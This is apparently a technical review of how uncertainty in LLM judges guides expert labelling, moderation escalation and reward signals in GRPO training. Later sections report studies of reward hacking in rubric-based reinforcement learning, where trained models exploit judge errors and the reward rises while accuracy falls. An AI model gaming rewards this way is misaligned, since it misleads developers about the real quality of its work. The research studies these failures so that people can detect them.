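Lail first tested whether the two parts can be separated. The experiment used 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases, so the true split for each item was known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Up to ten actual rolls then served as the expert labels. The randomness of a die stands in for disagreement among experts, since further rolls do not reduce it.

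The descriptions came in four grades, from no information to nearly complete information. The judge's error is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true probabilities of the three faces, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence (0–100) | Spread across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 | 0.0002 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
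| Direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 | 0.0018 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 | 0.0006 |

The judge's stated confidence was highest when it had no information about the die and low when its predictions were almost exactly right. Perhaps it was rating its confidence that one third for each face is the best guess about an unknown die, which is correct but is different from confidence about the die itself. The spread across paraphrases was no better as a warning, because the judge predicted an even split whatever the wording when it had no information, so its answers varied least in those cases.

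Lail's estimates did much better. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. For estimated disagreement, the correlations were −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the true randomness. As the experiment revealed more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

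Lail gave the regression each description's grade, one of four, as an input. A developer would rarely have such a clean indicator of what information the judge has. Total entropy also tracked the error fairly well here, with a correlation of 0.57, because the judge predicted an even split when it lacked information. The dice results therefore show that the two parts can be separated, but not that separating them leads to better choices.

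The formula also predicted the dice no better than the judge did. When the judge saw the rolls and revised its own prediction, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.262 for the Dirichlet update. This is effectively a tie, although Lail describes it as a loss for the judge. The formula does add an estimate of how much evidence supports each prediction.

### Real disagreement about 3,113 sentence pairs

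The second experiment used ChaosNLI, which contains 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge predicted how the 100 would split. Lail gave the method between zero and ten of the human labels per pair, then used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs (311) for further labels. A separate half of the annotators supplied the true split. The table shows how much error the new labels removed in total across the chosen pairs.

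| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected drop in squared error | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest verbalized confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 1.7 to 11.9 units. Lail had also planned to test a different rule, the expected drop in squared error, but its advantage over entropy could be due to chance. The gains are also modest in absolute terms, since fifteen units over 311 pairs is about 0.05 per pair, compared with the judge's average error of 0.458.

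The simple rule did as well as the other because both chose mainly pairs with few labels. The regression estimated that almost every prediction was worth four to six labels, presumably because the pairs are all short and similar, so the judge's predictions are about equally informative for each. Lail had set up the experiment so that the number of labels ranged from zero to ten, and differences in total evidence came mostly from these label counts.

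When a developer starts with a batch that nobody has labelled, every count is zero, so the simple rule cannot rank the items. If trust is also about the same for every item, all items have nearly the same evidence, and ranking by ignorance gives almost the same order as ranking by entropy. Lail's method can justify its complexity only where the judge is much more familiar with some kinds of item than others. In simulations with such differences, the method came close to the best possible choice, while ranking by entropy fell 81 percentage points short, barely better than the 85 points for random choice. But the simulated data followed the same model that the method assumes. Lail says that no public dataset has both large differences in familiarity and enough human labels to test the method on real data.

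Lail works at Composo, which provides software for evaluating applications built on language models. The paper nevertheless states that the simple rule was not beaten.

### Learning to predict errors in content moderation

Labels can also teach a system to recognize the judge's errors directly. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for content moderation, where a judge decides whether a post or video breaks a rule and can pass it to a human moderator. Most of the researchers work at the company Zefr. They trained a simple regression on past verdicts to predict whether a new verdict is correct, using three kinds of predictor:

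- token probabilities, such as the entropy over the most probable tokens and the gap between the top two
- verbalized confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from very low to very high
- two extra verdicts that the judge may give in place of yes or no, one for missing evidence and one for a rule that doesn't cover the case.

The researchers ran the judges once at temperature 0, so they could not use sampling spread to choose which items experts should label. They rejected repeated sampling as too expensive at the scale of a moderation service. They also left out step-by-step reasoning, which raised the judges' confidence without making that confidence more accurate.

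The two extra verdicts resemble Lail's split, but they are the judge's own reports. Bachar and colleagues send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use gaps in the rules to revise the guidelines. They class a gap in the rules as epistemic uncertainty. In Lail's terms it may well be disagreement, because moderators can read the same vague rule differently. More labels would not resolve that disagreement, so it would be more useful to rewrite the rule.

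On a text dataset from OpenAI, the best single token-probability signal gave GPT-4o mini an AUROC of 0.836, and the learned predictor raised it to 0.935. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, the gain was less than 0.01. Results on 1,500 short videos were mixed, and the AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.752 to 0.683. Token probabilities contributed more than any other signal for most judges. Leaving out verbalized confidence raised costs by roughly 5 to 15%.

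Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a human review at 0.64 times the cost of a missed error and report that their method cut costs by up to 71%. But their formula adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the same amount for every caught one, so each catch lowers the total twice. The table shows the recalculated result for GPT-4o mini, whose test set contained 150 errors among about 900 verdicts. The numbers of caught and missed errors follow from the paper's accuracy scores.

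| | No human review | Gap between top two tokens | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts sent to a human | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Total cost, in missed errors, if a review costs 0.64 | 150 | 245 | 140 |
| Total cost, in missed errors, if a review costs 0.1 | 150 | 66 | 60 |

The learned predictor caught almost as many errors as the simple signal with fewer than half the reviews, but at the paper's prices it saves only 7% compared with no review at all. A review costs 0.64 times as much as a missed error, so reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong, and here 71% were. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, which may be closer to the truth for posts that endanger children, both methods save more than half the cost of no review.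 The simple signal is then nearly as good as the learned one, so the price of an error can matter more than the choice of signal.

### Labels that estimate an average

Often a developer only wants to know how good a chatbot is overall and can tolerate some wrong verdicts. Each label then also provides information about the unlabelled items. The usual estimate is the judge's average score over all items plus the average difference between the human and judge scores (human minus judge) on the labelled items.

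Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, and experts label 100 of them at random. Of those 100, the judge passes 81 and the experts pass 72. The judge's pass rate is nine percentage points too high in this sample, so subtracting nine points from its overall rate of 80% gives an estimate of 71% for the whole set. This correction also accounts for errors that the judge repeats on every run, which don't show up in sampling spread.

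Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls this a two-stage design. In the first stage the judge rates all N items, and in the second humans rate a sample of them. If the developer knows each item's chance of selection, and weights the labelled items accordingly, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A better judge only makes it more precise. The number of human ratings needed follows from Kim's variance formula:

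n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

n* is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge. R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from the judge's. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings do the work of 200. Further judge ratings hardly help, because n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. With an R² of 0.1, at least 180 of the 200 human ratings remain necessary.

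The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study. If the estimate makes the judge look better than it is, the developer will collect too few human ratings and get a less precise answer than planned.

### Dividing the labels between groups

Sampling at random treats all items alike. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, instead sort items into groups and sample within each. Their rule for dividing n labels is

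nₖ = n × Nₖsₖ / Σ Nⱼsⱼ

Nₖ is the number of items in group k, and sₖ is the standard deviation of the gap between human and judge scores in that group. A group gets more labels if it is large or if the judge's error varies a lot within it. If the judge scores every item in a group exactly two points too high, one label is enough to find the correction.

In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. To match 200 human ratings, the best division needs 94 labels, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Kim compares this with a division that needs 195, but that division puts 150 labels in the first group, where the judge is already good. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the best division saves about 7% of the labels. Across the cases Kim tried, the saving was at most 12.9%, and with R² values of 0.6 and 0.3 it was just over 2%.

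Mozer and colleagues likewise found that giving extra labels to difficult groups has limited benefits. Most of the gain in their simulations came from separating items the judge scores too generously from those it scores too harshly, for example long answers from short ones. A random sample might by chance contain too many long answers, and sampling each group separately removes that source of error.

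This rule can use judge spread only to guess sₖ before any labels exist or to form the groups. The guess can be poor because spread leaves out any systematic error that varies from item to item. Even a good guess helps little here. Suppose a judge votes unanimously on 900 items and gets 10% of them wrong, and splits its votes on another 100 and gets 60% of those wrong. Arana and colleagues found error rates close to these for models answering questions. Suppose also that every error is a bad answer that the judge passed. The table shows three ways to use 100 expert labels.

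| Labels on unanimous items | Labels on split items | Errors corrected | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 3.1 points |
| 85 (by the rule) | 15 (by the rule) | about 18 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 8.5 points |

Spread is useful for correcting individual items, since concentrating labels on split votes corrects more than three times as many errors. But doing so also makes the estimated average almost three times less precise, because ten labels then represent 900 items. Even the best use of spread improves the average's precision only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

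*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes having experts label only the items the judge is least confident about. This is even worse for estimating an average, because it provides no information about the judge's errors on the other items.

A developer can also give each item its own chance of selection. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) explain that the best chance is proportional to the expected size of the error on that item, including systematic error. A measure of uncertainty only approximates this error, and overconfidence makes relying on it risky. An item with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 items when it is drawn, so a single confident error can make the estimate very inaccurate. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which items to label in tasks about political bias, politeness and misinformation,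 the estimates were often less precise than with random sampling.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) showed that the estimate remains correct on average even when the confidence scores are bad, so bad scores reduce precision without creating bias. Li and colleagues limit this loss by making the items' chances of selection more equal, to a degree that depends on how well the scores predict errors on items that already have labels. In their experiments, this method was essentially never worse than random sampling and sometimes did much better. Nobody has run this comparison with sampling spread as the score.

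*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses sampling variance more directly, running the judge more times on items whose scores vary more. But its budget covers judge runs, not human labels.

### A small sample that resembles the whole

Before relying on a judge, a developer may want to know how well its scores correlate with human ones. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of items that gives a good estimate of this correlation. The method draws 20 random sets of, say, 25 items, calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each set, and picks the set where that agreement is closest to the figure for all items. Humans then label only this set. The method uses agreement between different models instead of the spread of one judge, and it aims for a typical sample, not a difficult one.

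Unell and colleagues tested the method with five models on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. Its estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the true correlation than those from random samples, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. For medical texts, they calculate that 25 labels could replace 50, which would save $1,041.67 if an expert costs $500 an hour and needs five minutes per label.

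The benefit for any one developer is less certain, because a developer normally draws just one sample. Averaged over 40 trials, the method had a smaller error than random sampling in 83.8% of the comparisons, but in single trials it did so only 53.8% of the time. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from avoiding a few very unrepresentative samples. The gain was largest with the fewest labels, and with 50 labels the method beat random sampling in about half of the single trials.

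### Which humans count as right

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but annotators disagree. In ChaosNLI, the label splits from two groups of 50 annotators differed by 0.158 on average for the same sentence pair. Some of the judge's measured error of 0.458 therefore comes from noise in the labels.

By a standard result, a judge cannot correlate with a panel's average rating at more than √R, where R is the reliability of that average, meaning its correlation with the average from a second panel of the same kind. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated this limit for SummEval, the collection of news summaries from the conformal experiments. Three experts had a reliability of 0.713 on relevance, which puts the limit at 0.845. The best judge, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.594, about the same as a single expert compared with the other two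 (0.595).

SummEval also has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from five crowdworkers. Averaged over four criteria, the same judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. From the smallest model to one 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

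The crowdworkers' panel was as reliable as the experts', and each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did. Crowd ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and not at all on which system had written it, although the benchmark is meant to compare systems. The two panels also worked differently, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. Narayanan can't say which difference caused the gap.

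Correcting for label noise would not reveal this problem. Dividing the judge's correlation with the crowd by the limit of about 0.91 leaves the correlation at 0.04. More labels from the same panel would not reveal the problem either, since they would only measure the panel's average more precisely.

The panel is thus chosen before the items, and this choice also determines how much labelling a judge can save. In Kim's formula, a correlation of 0.55 gives an R² of about 0.30, so with 1,600 judge ratings, 145 expert ratings would be as informative as 200 without the judge. With the crowdworkers as the panel, the same judge would save no labelling.

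## Leaving disputed responses out of reinforcement learning updates

A training run can need thousands or even millions of judge scores, far too many for humans to check. A developer can instead leave responses with doubtful scores out of the update. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) tried this with pairs of judges, dropping the responses on which the two strongly disagreed. The best version beat every judge used alone on a health benchmark, but its lead was no larger than the differences that seem to arise by chance between training runs. The rule also can't catch a flaw that both judges reward. The paper measured disagreement between judges and the token probabilities within each judge, not sampling spread.

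### How a score becomes an update

Liu and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of responses, and the judge scores all of them. Each response then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the response's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a strength proportional to the advantage. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

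Suppose four responses get rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −1.34 and −0.45.

Advantages depend only on differences from the group mean, so a systematic error is harmless if it is the same for every response in the group, such as a judge scoring each one 0.1 too high. Errors that vary within a group, such as a bonus for long answers, change the advantages.

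Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny error into a large update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that advantages grow when the rewards in a group vary little. If four equally good responses get 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last has an advantage of 1.73, which is higher than the 0.8 response's advantage above. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage also depends on the group size and the formula for the standard deviation.

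### Random errors in the scores

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often GRPO pushes a response in the right direction when the judge makes random errors. For a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability is

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

SNR is the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors, G is the group size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses and errors as large as the true differences (an SNR of 1), the sign is right 86% of the time. Averaging four independent runs of the judge would raise the SNR to 4 and the probability to 98%.

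Averaging removes only the errors that change from run to run. Zheng and colleagues had three judges, run at temperature 0, score group travel plans. They repeated each request five times and also reworded or reordered each plan without changing its content. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores on every exact repeat, but the variance of its scores across the rewritten versions ranged from 0.12 to 1.72. Sampling spread would not have shown that wording was affecting its scores.

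In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability directly and trained models with the same judges. They ran each judgment five times in several output formats. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but training with judges that gave a verdict followed by an explanation produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in 7 of 8 settings and led to better models in 10 of 16, perhaps because they produced fewer ties within groups.

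A more repeatable format is therefore not reliably better for training. These results are for whole formats, so they don't show whether dropping the individual responses with the most sampling spread would help. Some developers reduce the spread instead. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, ran its judge at a temperature of 0.1 to reduce random variation in the rewards.

### Weighting each judge by its confidence

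Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical or science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge read the question, the response and the rubric, and returned a single rating with no explanation.

Their first signal is the probability p(k) that a judge assigns to each rating k from 1 to 5. From one call they calculate an expected rating, a variance and a weight:

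E = Σ k p(k)

V = Σ (k − E)² p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + V)

The reward from two judges is their weighted average, divided by 5 to fit the reward scale:

r = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5(c₁ + c₂))

Suppose one judge assigns a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. A second judge assigns 50% each to ratings of 1 and 5, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The reward is 0.78, compared with 0.71 if both judges were weighted equally.

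This variance is closely related to sampling spread. Because these judges write nothing before the rating, it almost exactly equals the variance of their ratings over infinitely many runs at temperature 1.

The weights usually differ less than in this example. If a judge's samples are split evenly between 3 and 4, the weight is still 0.8, compared with 1 when all the samples agree. The weight is also 1 when all the samples agree on a wrong score.

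### Dropping a disputed response

The second signal is the gap between the two judges' ratings, divided by the largest gap the scale allows. If the result exceeds a threshold τ, the system treats the response as disputed. With a τ of 0.30 and expected ratings on a 5-point scale, that means a gap of more than 1.2 points.

The system then replaces the disputed reward with the mean reward of the undisputed responses in the group. If the third response in the earlier example is the disputed one, its reward becomes 0.6, the mean of the other three, and the standard deviation falls to 0.141.

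| Response | Original reward | Original advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third (disputed) | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.41 |

A response's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, is multiplied by its advantage. The third response has an advantage of zero, so it contributes nothing. Many GRPO runs also penalize drift from the original model, and that penalty would still apply to the third response, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

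Dropping one response also changes the update for the others. The second response no longer contributes, because its reward happens to equal the new mean, and the update discourages the fourth about three times as strongly as before. It is unclear from the settings Liu and colleagues list whether their runs divided by the standard deviation. Without the division, the fourth response's advantage would only double, from −0.1 to −0.2.

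### Results on HealthBench

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics, and graded the answers with GPT-4o mini.

| Source of the reward | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
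| GPT-4o mini alone (best single judge) | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weights and dropping | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

Weighting by each judge's own confidence did not beat the best single judge, and the pair that used only these weights scored slightly below either of its members. Disagreement between judges looks more useful, since dropping disputed responses raised the first pair's score by 4.0 points and the second's by 3.4.

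Two further runs make the benefit of dropping less certain. When the second pair used whole-number ratings without confidence weights, dropping disputed responses gave a score of 0.295, well below either judge alone. For this pair, dropping and confidence weighting were each worse than a single judge when used separately, but together they gave the best result in the study. In the other run, GPT-4o mini supplied the whole reward, and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to drop. The model trained this way scored 0.342, which is 0.3 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o mini and no filter.

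One test used GPT-4o mini to grade models that it had helped to train. To check for bias, Liu and colleagues regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. The version with weights and dropping still came first, at 0.355. The first pair with dropping fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone at 0.332, so its small lead over the best single judge depends on which model does the grading.

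A simple penalty for long answers helped about as much as dropping disputed responses did for the first pair. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the penalty raised the score of the model trained by GPT-4o mini from 0.296 to 0.314 and more than halved the average answer length. Dropping disputed responses raised the first pair's score from 0.314 to 0.330 on the same prompts.

On GPQA Diamond, the science questions Ding used, the version with both signals got 41.2% right and the best single judge got 40.6%. The test half had 99 questions, so the difference is less than one question. Liu and colleagues trained five models per method for this test and report that the gain was not statistically significant.

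Ratings for one run of the best version cost $4.46, of which GPT-4o mini accounted for $0.99. For $4.46, GPT-4o mini could have rated every response four times. The study did not compare its method with those repeated ratings, so it doesn't show whether the second judge is worth its price.

### An irregular threshold sweep

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several. The table shows the results for Gemini and DeepSeek on the 1,000-prompt subset.

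| Threshold τ | Responses dropped | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 | 0.295–0.335 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.254–0.294 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.312–0.351 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.281–0.323 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | 0.233–0.271 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that 0.30 is the best threshold because lower thresholds remove too much of the training signal and higher ones remove too little. But the scores do not rise to a peak and then fall. Compared with dropping no responses, dropping 2% lowered the score by four points, while dropping 5% raised it by 1.6 points. The intervals for no dropping and for the best threshold also overlap.

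The pattern looks more like chance differences between training runs. This pair gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so a gap of two points counts as 2/9, or 0.22, and a gap of three points as 0.33. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both fall between those values, so they define the same rule. If the code follows the published formula, these were two runs of the same experiment, yet their scores differ by 2.9 points. That is more than both the 1.6 points gained by dropping disputed responses on this subset and the 2.5-point lead of the best version over the best single judge. The printed intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between runs.

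The comparison of weighting formulas supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues replaced the weight c with the probability of the judge's most probable rating. If one judge is sure of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 3 and 4, the original formula gives an average rating of 3.78 and the replacement gives 3.83. With the replacement, the trained model's score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266 on the same prompts. That is a larger drop than such small changes in the reward should cause.

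For the second pair, Liu and colleagues picked the threshold on half of the HealthBench prompts, and the model scored 0.362 on the other half. This rules out a threshold that merely suited the first half, but not a lucky training run, because an unusually good model would do well on both halves. Training several models with each method, as they did for GPQA, would show whether luck explains the result.

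### When one judge is right

In later runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the system dropped 25% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses, so the disputes came mostly from it being the more lenient judge.

A constant difference in leniency between the judges distorts the choice of which responses to drop, though it would not matter if their ratings were simply averaged, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If GPT-4o mini usually rates responses one point higher than DeepSeek does and the limit is 1.2 points, the system drops a response when GPT-4o mini's rating is just over 0.2 points higher than usual relative to DeepSeek's, but keeps one when it is two points lower than usual. Subtracting each judge's average rating before comparing the two judges' ratings would fix this.

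Some of the disputes were about real mistakes. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the response said that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Weighting the ratings by confidence would not have helped, because both judges were nearly certain and the average would still have been about 3.5. Dropping the response kept the update from rewarding it, but also discarded DeepSeek's correct low rating, so the model being trained did not learn to avoid the mistake.

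Liu and colleagues warn that their rule could also exclude cases where only one judge correctly flags a safety problem. In the worked example, suppose the third response got its low reward because one judge noticed a dangerous drug dose and the other missed it. Without the rule, the update discourages this response as strongly as it encourages the best one. The rule removes the dangerous response's effect and makes the update push harder against the fourth response, which may be harmless.

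Using the lower of the two ratings as the reward would preserve such warnings, but also false alarms. The study did not test this option. Liu and colleagues did try bringing the dropped responses back after 10 to 50 further steps, with new rewards based on how the model's own probabilities had changed, but the results were no better.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping conflicting rewards separate. The method samples several responses and credits the best one under each possible reward function, so the model continues to produce different kinds of response. This suits questions with several good answers. It would handle the drug dose poorly, because if the lenient judge scored the dangerous response highest, the model would learn to keep giving it.

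### Flaws that both judges reward

A response that exploits a weakness in both judges gets two high ratings and stays in the update. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests choosing judges that agree with each other to reduce noise in the reward. Such judges would also produce fewer disputes to act on, and because judges' errors are correlated, agreement is weak evidence that a reward is right. The same study found that judges with similar overall accuracy had quite different rates of false approval, the kind of error that training can exploit.

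Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using one judge to check each rubric criterion. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

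| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the model had stopped improving. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

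A stricter second judge could catch some of these errors, because GPT-OSS-120B made only about a seventh as many. But the two judges made similar kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or only touched on the right topic. This suggests that training could produce responses that both judges wrongly credit, though it does not prove that they made errors on the same responses here.

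The training runs by Liu and colleagues may have been too short for such exploitation to build up. Each used 6,400 responses, while the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used about a million. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge a known bias and observe when the model begins to exploit it. Giving the same bias to one judge of a pair, and then to both, would show how much the dropping rule protects against exploitation in each case.

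Judges can also agree because they all follow the same incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. When judging without the rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims, which may have widened the contrast.

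The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing more, and any two judges that apply the rubric faithfully will agree that it has improved.

HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things a response should contain. The gains that Liu and colleagues report there may therefore partly reflect longer answers that satisfy more criteria. GPQA scores only the final answer, so extra material does not raise the score, and they found no significant gain there.

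## Asking a stronger judge when a reward model is uncertain

Dropping a disputed response keeps a doubtful score out of the update, but the model being trained then learns nothing from that response. A training system can instead get a better score from a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small reward model for most comparisons and sent the ones it was least sure about to a large reasoning model. This improved accuracy much more than sending the same number at random, but the models trained this way gained little. They measured uncertainty as distance from the reward model's training data, not as sampling spread. Distance can flag an unfamiliar item even when repeated scoring would always give the same result.

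### Measuring distance from the training data

The reward model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues trained on 6,766 human preferences between two responses. It takes a prompt and a pair of responses and returns one number, the estimated difference in reward. It generates no text and draws no random samples, so it has no sampling spread to measure.

From its hidden state, the model computes a list of features φ and a raw difference g. The uncertainty u and the final difference p are

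u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

p = g / u

The matrix Σ summarizes the training pairs. The product φᵀΣφ is small for a pair that resembles many of them and large for an unfamiliar one. The constant λ is set to 10. The lowest possible u is 1. If g is 2 and u is 1, the first response has an 88% chance of being better. If g is still 2 but u is 1.4, p falls to 1.43 and the chance falls to 81%.

When g is near zero, the two responses look equally good, and people may also disagree about which is better. A large u means that the reward model was trained on few similar pairs. Xu and colleagues, like Lail, act only on uncertainty caused by a lack of data, so they use u alone to decide which pairs go to the stronger judge.

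### How the judge's verdict enters the update

For each prompt, the model in training writes four responses, which makes six pairs. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then picks a winner or declares a tie. The system converts this verdict to a difference of 2, −2 or 0. A response's advantage is its average difference from the other responses:

Aᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ / (K − 1)

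K is the number of responses, and the sum runs over the other three. Suppose the reward model scores the first response 0.5 above the second, 1.0 above the third and 0.3 below the fourth. The first response's advantage is then 0.4. If R1 makes the last comparison instead and ranks the first response higher, 2 replaces −0.3. The first response's advantage rises to 1.17, and the fourth's falls by 0.77.

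One verdict from R1 can therefore outweigh several from the reward model. The number of calls implies that R1 judged each pair once, in one order, so the system would not detect a bias towards the first position or a verdict that would change on a second run.

### Accuracy compared with random routing

The fairest test of the uncertainty measure is to compare it with sending the same number of pairs to R1 at random. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which a polished style can make the worse answer look better.

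| Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

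Sending the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs to R1 gained 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 for random routing. The paper uses "equal cost" to mean an equal number of calls, but R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. Interpolating between the random-routing results suggests that, for equal time, the lead from sending 44.1% of pairs would shrink from 4.8 points to about 3.4. The advantage was clearer on RewardBench, an easier test. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while random routing needed 42.5% of the pairs and 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

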